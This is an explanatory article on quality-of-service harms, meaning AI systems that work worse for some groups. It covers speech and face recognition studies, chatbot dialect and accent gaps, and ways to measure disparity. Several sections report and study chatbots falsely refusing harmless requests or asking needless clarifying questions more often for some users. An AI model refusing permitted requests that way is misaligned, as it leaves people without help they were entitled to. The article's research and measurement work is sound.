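# Quality-of-service harms: when an AI system works worse for some users, and how that is shown

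## What a quality-of-service harm is and where the idea came from

A quality-of-service harm occurs when an AI system works less well for one person or group than for another. Speech recognition, the software that turns spoken words into text, provides the clearest examples. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2023) quotes a user who speaks, because of race and location, "in a certain way that some voice technology may not comprehend". The results changed when this person dropped the dialect. The software had worked less well for this user than for other people, though it had not denied them a job or a loan or produced a slur. The same thing can happen with a phone that unlocks by recognising its owner's face, a search engine or a chatbot.

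*Fairness in Machine Learning*, the user guide to Fairlearn, a free toolkit for checking AI systems, defines quality-of-service harms as those that can occur when a system works less well for one person than for another, "even if no opportunities, resources, or information are extended or withheld". The guide's examples are uneven accuracy in face recognition, document search and product recommendation.

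The definition is based on how a system affects people, regardless of why it falls short or whether anyone meant it to. For example, a face-recognition phone lock may often fail for people with dark skin because the developers trained it on too few dark-skinned faces, because the camera exposes such faces badly, or because the team never tried the product on anyone unlike themselves. Several of these causes can occur together and make one another worse. Fairlearn sets causes aside because they are hard to tell apart, and the phone's owner has the same problem whatever the cause. The harm can also occur without anyone being prejudiced, and Fairlearn's guide even avoids the words "bias" and "debiasing" for what its software does. The drawback of defining the harm by its effect is that engineers can establish that something is wrong without learning what to repair.

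The definition also compares one person with another, but in practice researchers compare groups. Every system fails sometimes, so one user's trouble with a voice assistant shows very little. Some definitions refer to groups directly. Wallach and Dudík's *Fairness-related harms in AI systems*, for example, describes systems that fail to give "different groups of people" a similar quality of service. The groups may differ by race, sex, age or disability, or by something else, such as whether they are native speakers of a language.

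An error rate is the share of cases in which a system fails. A speech recogniser that makes 7 errors in every 100 words has an error rate of 7 percent. A single overall rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose nine users in ten speak a dialect that the recogniser handles with 5 errors per 100 words, while the tenth speaks one that it handles with 25. If everyone speaks the same amount, the overall rate is 7 percent, even though the tenth user gets five times as many errors as the others. Reporting results group by group means computing the rate separately for each group and showing the figures side by side. Fairlearn's software does this for common measures of accuracy and error, and also gives the overall value and the gap between the best and worst groups.

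### How quality of service became a category of its own

The vocabulary goes back to a keynote that Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, gave in December 2017 at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. According to Gizmodo, she said that "bias" has a technical meaning in machine learning, related to errors in estimation and sampling, and that people in the field talked less about the unequal effects of their systems on different populations. She divided the resulting harms into two kinds. An allocative harm occurs when a system "allocates or withholds a certain opportunity or resource", such as a mortgage. A representational harm occurs when a system reinforces the low standing of a social group, for example through stereotypes. Crawford's list of publications includes a 2017 conference paper named after this division, *The Problem With Bias: Allocative Versus Representational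 Harms in Machine Learning*, written with Solon Barocas, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach.

Some failures don't clearly fit either of Crawford's two types. A camera that misreads certain faces doesn't allocate a resource, and it doesn't necessarily depict anyone as inferior. By early 2019, a group from Microsoft, Spotify and two universities had given such failures their own category. The slides for their conference tutorial, *Challenges of incorporating algorithmic ‘fairness’ into practice* (Holstein, Wallach and colleagues, 2019), start from Crawford's two types and then list "Quality of Service" separately, with the gloss "degraded user experience". One example is the Nikon S630, a compact camera whose blink warning kept appearing when members of an Asian American family had their eyes wide open. The slides also show that the kinds of harm can occur together. Their table marks a hiring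 system that ranks women below men for technical jobs as involving four of the five kinds listed.

The usual credit for the label goes to Sarah Bird and her co-authors, whom Shelby and colleagues cite for the white paper that introduced Microsoft's *Fairlearn* toolkit (2020). This seems fair for the exact phrase, since the white paper, dated 15 May 2020, uses "quality-of-service harms". The category is more than a year older. It appears in the tutorial and also in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, a conference paper by Madaio, Stark and colleagues from April 2020. The first item on its checklist for product teams is to look for harms of "allocation, quality of service, stereotyping, denigration, over- or under-representation", the same five that the white paper lists a few weeks later. Hanna Wallach co-wrote the 2017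 paper, the tutorial, the checklist and the white paper, so it looks like one circle of colleagues was already using the term before it gradually appeared in print.

Microsoft's white paper acknowledges that some harms are not severe, but argues that their cumulative effect "can be extremely burdensome or make people feel singled out or undervalued". For example, a device that mishears its owner every day could have this effect, even if each mistake is minor.

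The category moved from slides and white papers into company rules. The second version of Microsoft's *Responsible AI Standard* has a goal for quality of service, separate from its goal on allocating resources and opportunities. Product teams must identify the groups at risk of worse service, including groups that combine several characteristics. For each measure, they must write down any minimum level the system should reach for every group and the largest gap between groups they are aiming for. They must also tell customers where a product may miss those targets. The goal applies only to differences that the company "can remedy by building the system differently", and teams may record "justifiable factors", such as background noise, that account for a gap they could not close. Teams deciding what to do about a gap therefore have to consider its causes, which Fairlearn's definition leaves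 out.

### Two early measurements

The standard evidence for the category comes from two studies. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published the first, *Gender Shades*, in 2018. They gathered portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and sorted them by sex and by lighter or darker skin. They then tested three commercial programs that guess whether a face belongs to a man or a woman, made by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese provider Face++. Overall, the programs were right about 88 to 94 percent of the time, but error rates reached 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women and never exceeded 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men. Sorting by sex or skin alone would have obscured this gap, because the errors were concentrated among darker-skinned women.

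The companies responded quickly. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on newer versions in *Actionable Auditing* (2019), the error rate on darker-skinned women had dropped by roughly 18 to 30 percentage points, depending on the company. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would remove gender guessing from its face service. People still cite the 34.7 percent figure, but it comes from a 2017 product.

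*Gender Shades* had compared how well software worked on the faces of different groups, and Allison Koenecke and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for voices. Their *Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition* (2020) tested recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers. They measured the word error rate, which is the number of words the software got wrong, left out or inserted, divided by the number of words the person said. The average was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers, or about 35 and 19 mistakes per hundred words. Shelby and colleagues repeat these averages in their review.

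Koenecke and colleagues found that the gap was just as large when they compared only identical phrases spoken by both groups. This suggested that the problem lay in how the software handled sound, rather than in Black speakers' use of unfamiliar words or grammar. The companies have kept changing their recognisers since, so these averages, too, are historical and don't show the size of the gap in a voice product on sale in 2026.

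Both studies found a disparity, meaning a difference between groups in some measure of how well a system works. Neither observed anyone being harmed, since the politicians were not trying to use the face software and the interviewees were talking to a person. Finding out how such a disparity affects people requires studying users.

### Alienation, labour and loss

Shelby and colleagues reviewed 172 articles and frameworks on harm from algorithmic systems and sorted the harms into five categories. One category is quality-of-service harms, which they divide into three forms.

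Alienation is the estrangement a person feels while using a system that does not recognise who they are. They may feel it as annoyance, disappointment or anger. One user of voice technology said "it doesn't feel inclusive when I have to change how I speak".

Increased labour is the extra time or effort that members of some groups must spend to get the result that others get without it. Another user said, "I modify the way I talk to get a clear and concise response". The first user also altered their speech for a machine, but complained about how it felt rather than describing the work. An error rate can miss both harms, because users who have learned to speak in a way the software handles well will get fewer errors.

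In the third form, loss of service or benefit, the system delivers less than it should, or nothing. The example is a message that came out as the opposite of what the speaker had intended and "cost somebody else a lot (of time)", so part of the damage fell on a person who had not used the software. This loss can also lead to an allocation harm. If an employer asks for job applications on video and software processes the speech, an applicant may not get the job because the software recognized their speech badly.

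The scheme is useful, but its evidence is narrower than you might expect from the number of articles. All three accounts that Shelby and colleagues use to illustrate these forms come from one study of speech recognition. They finished collecting their material in July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT was released.

### From voice assistants to language models

A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict how a text continues. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. The resulting model can hold a conversation, and most chatbots today are language models with a chat interface.

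In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) apply the older term to large language models, defining quality-of-service harms as disparities in how useful a model is to users from different sociodemographic groups. Their main example is dialect. Citing earlier studies, they report that models are worse at classifying text, translating, answering questions and holding a conversation for speakers of non-standard dialects.

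Unlike Fairlearn, they define the harm and also give a cause, saying that such gaps often start in the training data. One common method of filtering low-quality text collected from the web uses a small language model fitted to Wikipedia to measure how surprising each document is, and discards documents above a threshold. Spam scores high, but so does a sensible post in a minority dialect, so the large model is trained on little text in that dialect. Later stages of training can introduce a similar skew. In OpenAssistant, a volunteer project that collected conversations and ratings for these stages, 89.1 percent of the contributors identified as male and their median age was 26. Such skews make a gap in service plausible, but only a comparison of the model's performance across groups can show whether a given product has one and how large it is.

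*The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (Smith, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a guide for people who build generative AI models, keeps alienation, increased labour and loss of service or benefit as the three forms of quality-of-service harm. But it describes alienation as a model's failure to acknowledge someone's identity characteristics, which may leave them annoyed or angry, whereas Shelby and colleagues treated the feeling itself as the harm. The newer wording is easier to test, because an auditor can inspect a model's answers without interviewing anyone. It also fits some cases badly, since a person may feel shut out by a chatbot that acknowledged their identity in every reply.

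Chatbots can also fail in a way that cameras and dictation software did not, by wrongly refusing a request. A refusal is a response that declines to do what the user asked, either openly ("I can't help with that") or by evasion, such as answering only in generalities. Many refusals are deliberate, because developers train their models to turn down dangerous requests. A false refusal is a refusal of something that the system's own rules allow, such as a harmless question about medication that resembles a request for poison. If a chatbot refused one group's harmless questions more often than another's, all three forms of harm could follow: users in that group would get no answer, have to rephrase the question, and might well conclude that the system treats people like them as suspects.

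Errors are harder to count for a chatbot than for a speech recognizer. A recording has one correct transcript, and any departure from it is an error, but a request to a chatbot may have many good answers, and sometimes the right response is to refuse. Practitioners had run into this problem well before the current generation of models. For the research behind their tutorial, Holstein and colleagues interviewed 29 people who worked on machine-learning products at ten technology companies. Several said that they struggled to use the published research on fairness. Most of its measures suit yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant bail or hire an applicant, while their own products included chatbots, tutoring software and search. One said that the usual alternative was to release the model and wait for complaints: "you know if there's fairness issues if someone raises hell".

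## How it differs from denied opportunities, stereotyping and general malfunction

A chatbot's refusal is also hard to classify, because it can be both a quality-of-service harm and an allocation harm. Suppose two people ask a chatbot whether they can drink alcohol with a particular painkiller, and it answers the first but tells the second only to see a doctor. The second user has received worse service than the first. That user has also been denied information, which Fairlearn counts as an allocation harm.

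The label still matters because it affects which measures people use. Fairlearn links allocation harms to demographic parity, which a yes-or-no system satisfies when it gives every group a yes equally often. If R is 1 when the chatbot refuses and 0 otherwise, and A is the user's group, demographic parity requires E[R | A = a] = E[R] for every group a, which means the refusal rate is the same for every group. This measure doesn't account for whether a refusal was right.

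Suppose two groups each send a chatbot 100 health questions. Ten of the first group's questions break the chatbot's rules, and it refuses only those ten. None of the second group's questions break the rules, but it refuses ten of them anyway. Both groups have a refusal rate of 10 percent, so demographic parity holds, even though only the second group has suffered false refusals. Another measure, equalized odds, detects the difference because it compares the groups separately among requests that should be refused and among those that shouldn't: E[R | A = a, Y = y] = E[R | Y = y], where Y records whether the rules call for a refusal. Among questions that don't break the rules, the refusal rates are 0 and 10 percent. Fairlearn recommends equalized odds as a diagnostic for both kinds of harm, so an auditor who isn't sure which label fits a refusal can start there.

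For an ordinary chatbot, quality of service is probably the more useful label, because the product only answers questions. The allocation label is also useful when a refusal deprives the user of more than an answer, for instance if a clinic's chatbot is the only way to book an appointment.

Hiring software is a much clearer case of allocation. *AI hiring tool disproportionately screened out Asian applicants, study finds* (Ryan General, 2026) describes a Stanford-led study of pymetrics, a platform that assesses job applicants. If every racial group had advanced at the rate of the most-selected group for each position, roughly 29,000 more applications from Asian job seekers would have advanced. Earlier audits had missed the problem because they looked at hiring outcomes in aggregate. These applicants lost a chance at a job, but the tool's customers were the employers, and to them the software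 may have seemed to work well.

### A correct answer in a condescending tone

A chatbot might tell everyone the right dose of a medicine but explain it to some users as if they were children. Those users get the information they came for, but the explanation harms them by implying that they have low ability. This is a representational harm that occurs through the service.

Representational harms can occur even when a system works the same for every user. One of Fairlearn's examples is a search engine that omits Cahokia, the remains of a large Native American settlement, when someone asks about historical sites near St. Louis. Everyone who types the query gets the same incomplete list, but the list leaves out a people's history as if it did not exist, which Fairlearn calls an erasure harm.

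Sources differ somewhat on how to classify tone, though. Shelby and colleagues count alienation as a quality-of-service harm, and a user whom a chatbot talks down to may well feel alienated, so on their scheme the condescending answer could fall under both headings. *From Seeing it to Experiencing it* (2026), a conference paper on models that process speech directly, separates quality-of-service disparities, such as off-topic or low-effort responses, from bias in the content of otherwise coherent answers. This narrower definition is more practical for testing, because tone and usefulness can vary independently, and a single score for both would hide this.

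In *The Voice Behind the Words*, Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026) measured respectfulness and helpfulness separately. They used voice cloning to produce the same 40 questions, with and without hesitations, in six English accents, with one male and one female voice per accent. They played the recordings to three speech models and collected 2,880 answers. A language model acting as judge then compared pairs of answers to some of the questions without being given the speakers' accents. On respectfulness, 88 percent of the comparisons were ties. On helpfulness, answers to the Eastern European voices did worse than answers to any other accent, with 142 wins and 192 losses. The answers the judge rated poorly were mostly vague rather than rude, and about half as long as the good ones.

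This would be a case of worse service delivered with equal courtesy, but the evidence is mixed. When the judge scored each answer on its own from 1 to 5, accent made no significant difference across the three models together. Eighteen human raters, who picked the most and least helpful answer from sets of four, ranked answers to the Eastern European and Chinese accents significantly below answers to the US accent. However, the study used only two voices per accent, so the difference could come from those particular voices or from flaws in the voice cloning.

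Mishearing could also explain part of it. Two of the models transcribed all six accents about equally well. The third, LFM2-Audio, had a word error rate of 57.4 percent for Eastern European voices and 15.1 percent for southern British ones, and it also had the widest gap in helpfulness between accents. Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues note that this model sometimes answered the question instead of transcribing it, which inflates the error rate. The cause makes little difference to the user, because a less helpful answer is worse service whether or not the model misheard the question.

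### When the user is not the person discussed

In the accent experiment, the speaker was also the person asking for help, but often these are different people. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, uses "first-person fairness" to mean fairness towards the user in a chat. Third-person fairness is fairness towards people whom a system ranks or judges, such as loan applicants or defendants awaiting sentence. Most earlier research was about third-person fairness. Eloundou and colleagues argue that chatbots call for more attention to first-person fairness, since people may use them more to write their own résumés than to screen other people's. OpenAI's rules also prohibit some of the riskiest third-person uses, such as high-stakes automated decisions about people's safety or rights.

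One conversation can involve both. In their example, Lakisha uses a chatbot to write a reference letter for Emily, who has applied for a job at Harvard. If the chatbot writes a weaker letter because of Lakisha's name, Lakisha has received worse service than other users, and Emily may lose the job even though she never used the chatbot. If the letter is weaker because of *Emily's* name, Lakisha still gets a poor letter, but so would anyone else who used the chatbot to write one for Emily. A test that changes only the user's name would find only the first problem.

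Studies of refusal are easy to misread on this point. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) tested whether models refuse abusive requests more readily when the target is one group rather than another. They inserted each of 41 groups, defined by gender, sexual orientation, religion or nationality, into 800 templates for harmful requests, such as an essay on why members of some group should not hold important jobs in technology. This produced 32,800 prompts, and another 9,600 prompts named combinations of groups, such as Mexican men. They sent the prompts to GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, running Gemini with two safety settings, and sorted the responses into compliance, partial refusal and full refusal.

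The models refused most often when a request attacked Jews or Muslims, and least often when it attacked Taoists. Of the 21 nationalities, Mexicans were among the three with the highest refusal rates in every model, while Americans, Canadians and the French consistently had some of the lowest. Averaged over the models, requests about transgender men and women were refused most often among the genders, and those about men and women least often. Differences across groups were statistically significant in 15 of the 16 combinations of model setting and attribute. The exception was gender in GPT-4o, for which the paper gives a p-value of 0.087 in its text and 0.209 in its table. Neither is significant, and the second matches the reported test statistic.

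Nothing in the prompts identified the user, so this doesn't show that chatbots serve Mexican or transgender users worse. Every prompt asked for abusive text, and refusing was always the right response. If anything, a high refusal rate means that the models protected a group better, and the groups left exposed were Americans, men and Taoists. Khorramrouz and Levy describe the possible harm as representational.

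The finding could still matter indirectly for service. A model that has learned to respond cautiously when a prompt mentions transgender people may also refuse harmless questions about them, which transgender users probably ask more often than other people do. That would be a quality-of-service harm, but testing for it requires harmless requests, and this study had none. The study also ran each prompt only once, and its automatic sorting was reliable only for full refusals, where it scored about 98 percent on a standard measure, compared with about 55 percent for partial refusals and compliance.

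Pictures raise the same problem. In *VISTA*, Liao, Deng and Ren (2026) showed six models images of people from five ethnic groups and asked the same questions about each. Phi-3.5-Vision refused 64.7 percent of the questions about Asian people and 49.1 percent of those about Middle Eastern people. Qwen2-VL refused 50.8 percent for Asian people and 35.4 percent for Black people. The other four models had refusal rates of at most 2.2 percent. The differences persisted when Liao and colleagues replaced the computer-generated faces with real photographs. Both models that refused often are small, and old by late 2026. Again, the results are grouped by the ethnicity of the person pictured, who may not be the user. If people upload photographs of themselves, though, the same refusal rates would describe unequal service.

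Kurt Schlosser reported in *Accent bias* (2026) that researchers at the University of Washington had models from Google and OpenAI score speakers in interviews and tests. The models gave American and British speakers higher scores than Chinese and Nigerian speakers, even when everyone read the same script. Because the script was the same, differences in what the speakers said can't explain the gap.

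When an employer uses software to score spoken job interviews, the employer is the user and the applicant is the person being judged. If a Nigerian applicant loses the job because of an unfairly low score, that is an allocation harm, and the employer has also had worse service because the score is misleading. If the same applicant uses the software to practise at home, the applicant is the user, and an unfairly low score is a quality-of-service harm.

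Using scoring results to predict how well a model advises people would also be risky. *VIBE* (2026), another test of voice bias, compared several tasks on recordings of 24 speakers with different first languages. Its measure of accent bias averaged 8.25 on a task called Advisory and 1.97 on one called Candidate Review. In that test, at least, the candidate review results would have badly understated the effect of accent on advice.

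### A system that fails everyone

If a chatbot invents court cases for every lawyer who uses it, it does real damage, but no group of lawyers is worse off than another. This is a general malfunction rather than a quality-of-service harm, and the fix is to make the chatbot more accurate for everyone.

Fairlearn's own measures don't fully separate quality-of-service harms from general malfunction. The one it links most closely to these harms is bounded group loss, which sets a ceiling on each group's average loss, a measure of how wrong the system's outputs are. The rule is E[loss(Y, f(X)) | A = a] ≤ ζ for every group a, where f(X) is the system's output, Y is the right answer and ζ is the ceiling. If the loss is the error rate and the ceiling is 10 percent, a system that errs 20 percent of the time for both of two groups breaks the rule, although there is no gap between them. A system with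 error rates of 1 and 9 percent satisfies it, although one group's error rate is nine times the other's. So whether a system stays under the ceiling doesn't settle whether it causes a quality-of-service harm. Microsoft's standard avoids this problem by asking product teams to set both a minimum level of performance and a maximum gap between groups.

The same error rate can also affect some users more than others. If dictation software gets one word in twenty wrong for everybody, most people can fix the mistakes on a keyboard, but someone who can't use their hands may be stuck with them. Whether this is a quality-of-service harm depends on whether the software's job is to transcribe words, which it does equally well for both users, or to produce a finished letter, which it doesn't. The second is closer to what people want from dictation software, so this case seems to belong in the category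 even though an audit of error rates would show no difference between users.

### Different answers that may be no worse

A difference between two users' answers does not by itself put either of them at a disadvantage. Eloundou and colleagues consider whether a chatbot should adapt to the demographic group that a user's name suggests. They note that adapting might, in some contexts, give users more of what they want on average, but that nobody can reliably infer a person's group from their name. Both points can be true. If a guess suits 80 percent of the people with a certain name, the average goes up, but the other 20 percent get an answer meant for someone else.

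Simpler wording can make a service worse or just different. Someone who asks for plain language and gets it has been well served. But suppose a pharmacist asks about a drug interaction, and the chatbot simplifies its answer because of her accent. If the answer leaves out dosage details that other pharmacists receive, her service is worse. If it has the same content in shorter sentences, it is only different, and she may even prefer it. It also helps to know whether she could get the fuller version by asking, though having to ask every time would be a small case of the increased labour that Shelby and colleagues describe.

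Stricter settings for minors are harder to classify. A fifteen-year-old who is refused a sexually explicit story receives less than an adult would. Fairlearn's definition disregards intent, so the company's wish to protect children doesn't settle the classification, which depends mostly on which users are compared. If age is a good reason for different rules, the comparable users are other fifteen-year-olds, and they get the same refusal. People who reject some of these restrictions, perhaps for seventeen-year-olds, will reject the comparison too.

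Two problems would remain even if everyone accepted the stricter rules for minors. The chatbot might refuse a teenager's question about puberty that those rules allow, which is a false refusal. And if the company estimates age from the way people write, it may mistake some adults for children. If this happened more often to adults who are still learning English, for example, they would get refusals that other adults don't. That would be a quality-of-service harm caused by the age estimate rather than by the rules.

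### Slow responses, paid plans and missing countries

Network engineers used the phrase "quality of service" long before fairness researchers did. They use it for the measurable performance of a connection, such as its delay or data loss, and for techniques that give some traffic priority. This unequal treatment is deliberate and usually sensible. For example, a network may send a video call ahead of a large download because a short delay disrupts the call but hardly affects the download.

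*Demographic Bias in Data Center Scheduling Systems*, by Sara Mahdizadeh Shahri, concerns quality of service in both the engineers' sense and the fairness sense. Mahdizadeh Shahri tested a common rule for busy servers, which is to process the shortest job first. She sent a document-search service simulated queries based on earlier research into men's and women's web searches, in which men's queries tend to be shorter. For each group, she measured the delay that only the slowest 1 percent of requests exceeded. At 1,000 queries per second, it was 1.4 milliseconds for men and 1.5 for women. At 3,500, it was 6.3 for men and 47.4 for women. The rule made the women's delay more than seven times as long at the higher load, although it didn't use anyone's sex.

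The extra 41 milliseconds is hardly a quality-of-service harm, because few people would notice it. Whether there is a disparity at all depends on the comparison. A man who typed an equally long query would have waited just as long as a woman, so matched requests would show no disparity, but comparing the two groups' actual searches would show a large one. Both comparisons are valid. The first shows whether the system treats users differently because of who they are, and the second shows how well it suits the way each group uses it. Since the definition of the harm ignores causes, a delay of this kind would count if it were long enough to bother people.

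Paid plans are closer to the engineers' sense of quality of service. A subscriber who gets faster answers from a better model has bought a higher level of service, so the fair comparison is with other subscribers on the same plan. If two people pay the same and one gets worse answers because of their dialect, that is a quality-of-service harm. A complaint that the price shuts out poorer users is about allocation, because it concerns who gets access to a resource. The same goes for a complaint that a company doesn't offer its chatbot in some country. If the company does sell the chatbot there, but the answers are worse in the local language than in English, the complaint is about quality of service.

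### A test for new cases

For a case that isn't on any of these lists, it helps to ask who the user is, what they wanted, and what comparable users got. Suppose a doctor writes up consultations with speech recognition software that handles most patients well but garbles the words of those with a strong regional accent. The doctor is the user and wanted an accurate record. Comparing doctors by their own accents shows no disparity, because every doctor with such patients has the same trouble. But the patients also rely on the software, even though they didn't choose it and may not know it is running. In Fairlearn's terms they are indirect stakeholders, people whom a system can harm although they are not necessarily its users or customers. They wanted the record to show what they said, and patients with other accents got that. So although the doctor's problem is a tool that works badly for part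 of the job, the patients have a complaint about a tool someone else uses, and the harm to them could become much more serious if the next doctor relies on the notes.

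## How service quality and user identity are made measurable

A study of quality-of-service harms has to measure how well a chatbot served a user and identify who that user is. Researchers can't observe either directly, so they have to infer both from things they can see. Fairlearn calls an idea of this kind a "construct". A measure has construct validity to the extent that it captures the intended idea in a meaningful and useful way. For example, household income is a common measure of socioeconomic status, but it would rank a retired millionaire with little income below a young nurse.

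### What counts as good service

Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) argue in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* that auditors must define quality separately for each product, because refusing to answer a direct question is a failure in a shopping assistant but can be the right response from a tutor. Khan Academy, for example, wants its tutoring chatbot, Khanmigo, to "guide learners to find the answer themselves", so a high refusal count might show that it is working as intended.

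Harvey and colleagues suggest looking for a standard of service quality in the company's documentation or in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives its chatbot. A company has little reason to object to being judged by its own standard. But a company that promises little will pass easily, so auditors also need some idea of what users want.

In their audit of Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, Harvey and colleagues counted incorrectness, meaning factual errors, and unsureness, meaning responses in which Rufus asked for more details or claimed not to have the information. For questions about a particular product, they counted an answer as correct if it pointed to relevant text on the product page. This rule is easy to apply, but it also accepts answers that point to the right text and explain it badly. Eloundou and colleagues used more measures: overall quality, relevance,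 accuracy, completeness, clarity, conciseness, tone, engagement, ethical considerations and refusal rate.

All of these measures have limits. Correctness works well when a question has one right answer, but it misses condescension and doesn't apply to a request for a birthday poem. A refusal rate doesn't count useless answers that aren't refusals. A relevant answer can still be wrong, and people disagree about which tone is rude.

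The number of turns a user needs is the most direct measure of increased labour, but it is ambiguous. A long conversation may mean that the user struggled or that they became curious, and a short one may mean that they gave up. Turn counts are also hard to test, because nobody can replay a whole conversation with a different user. If the chatbot's first answer had been different, the user's next message might have been different too. Most studies therefore score only the first answer. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, defend this choice by arguing that a user who gets a poor first answer must take extra turns to catch up, which is itself a burden.

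Requests for clarification are the hardest responses to classify. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, gave Google's Gemma 3 12B fragments of sentences from Wikipedia, such as "Criticism of anarchism mainly focuses on claims of", and asked for a one-sentence response. Some prompts stated the user's race or nationality, and others hinted at it through dialect. Only 38 of 13,206 responses were open refusals. When they also counted replies such as "please provide the full prompt", the total rose to 1,743.

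The wider definition also changed which group looked worst off. The model openly refused the self-described white user 15 times and the self-described Black user 7 times, numbers so small that the order could easily be due to chance. With the requests for clarification included, the totals were 455 for the white user and 637 for the Black user, out of 2,201 prompts each. Haq and Saldías argue that these requests were needless, since the model often completed the same fragment for a different user. That seems right for this experiment, although it is understandable to ask for the rest of an incomplete sentence. When a real question is ambiguous, asking for clarification may be the best answer, so it makes sense to report these requests separately from refusals.

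### How researchers score the answers

The easiest way to detect refusals is a keyword filter, which flags any response containing phrases such as "I cannot" or "As an AI". Haq and Saldías built their list after reading 250 examples, and two people then checked the filter on 504 responses. In that sample, it caught 98.5 percent of the refusals and never flagged a response that had done the task. But the sample had a much larger share of flagged responses than the full data, so the filter probably missed a somewhat larger fraction of refusals overall. A filter built around one model's stock phrases may also work badly on another model.

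Human raters can judge whether an answer would have helped, which no list of phrases can do, but they are slow and don't always agree. In a study by Zhou and colleagues, two people who rated the overall quality of 100 responses had an agreement of 0.71, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance.

A model judge is a language model that scores another model's responses. It can score millions of them, so researchers usually have people check a small sample. In Zhou and colleagues' sample, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.55 with the average human score, where 1 would mean the judge and the people ranked the responses identically. That is good enough to detect broad patterns, but individual scores may be far off.

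An AI judge can also be reliable on one question and poor on another. Eloundou and colleagues used GPT-4o to rate whether giving one answer from a pair to each group would reflect a harmful stereotype. Its ratings correlated with people's ratings at 0.86 for gender but only 0.34 for comparisons between Hispanic and white users. The check covered stereotypes and two features of style, but not how well GPT-4o judged accuracy or completeness. Its style ratings could be far too confident. In one case, it rated one of two answers as certain to be the simpler in language, while 55 percent of the people preferred the other.

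When Eloundou and colleagues told the judge which group had received which answer, it called nearly any difference a harmful stereotype, and often did so again after they swapped the labels. They therefore hid the groups from the judge. They also showed it each pair of answers in both orders and averaged the results, because a judge may favour whichever answer comes first.

Another common check is to compare two automatic judges. In *RAW* (2026), a study of how people react to refusals in real conversations, two judges agreed on 89 percent of first responses. Because refusals are usually rare, judges can agree this often by chance. If each judge had labelled a random 6 percent of responses as refusals, they would have agreed about 89 percent of the time.

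Haq and Saldías avoided model judges because having one language model grade another is circular. They used BERTScore, which compares the words of a response with those of a reference text and gives credit for similar meanings. Anyone who repeats the calculation gets the same score. But their reference was the original Wikipedia sentence, so the score measures how closely an answer resembled that sentence, which is only loosely related to how well it served the user.

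### Turning scores into a gap

Once every response has a score, a researcher can compute the failure rate e_a for each group a. For two groups, the simplest measures of disparity are the difference, e_b − e_a, and the ratio, e_b / e_a. With more than two groups, the usual measure is the largest rate minus the smallest, which ignores the groups in between. Fairlearn's ratio divides the smallest value by the largest, so 1 means equality and lower values mean a wider gap.

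A ratio also depends on whether it counts failures or successes. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) tested gpt-realtime-2, an OpenAI model that listens and replies in speech, on spoken comprehension questions. The model was correct on 93.8 percent of questions asked in General American voices and 88.1 percent of those asked in Mandarin-accented voices, a difference of 5.7 percentage points. Dividing the success rates gives 0.94, which looks like a minor shortfall. Dividing the error rates for the same answers, 11.9 by 6.2, gives 1.92, so the error rate was almost twice as high for Mandarin-accented voices.

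A system can improve by one measure and get worse by another. Suppose an update cuts a chatbot's failure rate from 10 to 4 percent for one group's requests and from 30 to 26 percent for another's. Both groups see fewer failures, but the gap between their failure rates grows from 20 to 22 percentage points.

| Measure | Formula | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in failure rates | max e − min e | 20 points | 22 points |
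| Ratio of failure rates | max e / min e | 3 | 6.5 |
| Ratio of success rates | min (1 − e) / max (1 − e) | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Worst-group failure rate | max e | 30% | 26% |

Both groups get better service after the update, but the difference between them grows and the ratio of their failure rates more than doubles. The ratio of their success rates barely changes. Worst-group performance, meaning how well the system works for the group it serves least well, improves. A company that wanted to look good would report worst-group performance, and a critic would report the ratio of failure rates. The safest practice is to publish the failure rate for every group, so that readers can compute whichever measure they prefer. Whether to aim for equality or for the best result for the worst-off group is a moral choice.

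Bounded group loss sets a ceiling on every group's average loss, so a system meets the standard only if its worst-served group is within the ceiling. If average loss is the failure rate and the ceiling is 28 percent, the chatbot in the example does not meet the standard before the update but does afterward, even though the difference between the groups has grown.

For refusals, equalized odds compares the groups separately on allowed and forbidden requests. The gap for each kind of request y is

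G_y = max_a E[R | A = a, Y = y] − min_a E[R | A = a, Y = y],

where R again marks a refusal and A the user's group. Equalized odds holds when both gaps are zero. The gap among allowed requests is the disparity in false refusals, so it is the more useful number for quality of service. The cost is that someone has to decide which requests the rules allow, and for a question about, say, medication doses, reasonable people may disagree.

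### Stated biographies and names

The standard way to test whether identity affects service is to use matched prompts, which are identical except for the identity signal. The method comes from studies of discrimination by people. In a 2004 experiment, which Eloundou and colleagues describe, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious applications for thousands of jobs. Applications with names such as Emily or Greg received 50 percent more callbacks than those with names such as Lakisha or Jamal. The researchers had assigned the names at random, so only the names could explain the gap.

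The most direct way to signal a user's identity to a chatbot is to state a biography. Elinor Poole-Dayan, Deb Roy and Jad Kabbara, for instance, put short descriptions of a user's education, English proficiency and country of origin before multiple-choice questions. The wording of each question stays the same across users. Because each question has a known answer, nobody needs to judge the quality of the response.

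A biography has the drawback of making the user's identity conspicuous. People seldom state their race before asking a question, and a model may treat the statement as a request to tailor the answer. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, offer this as one explanation for the strong effects of stated identities in their own tests.

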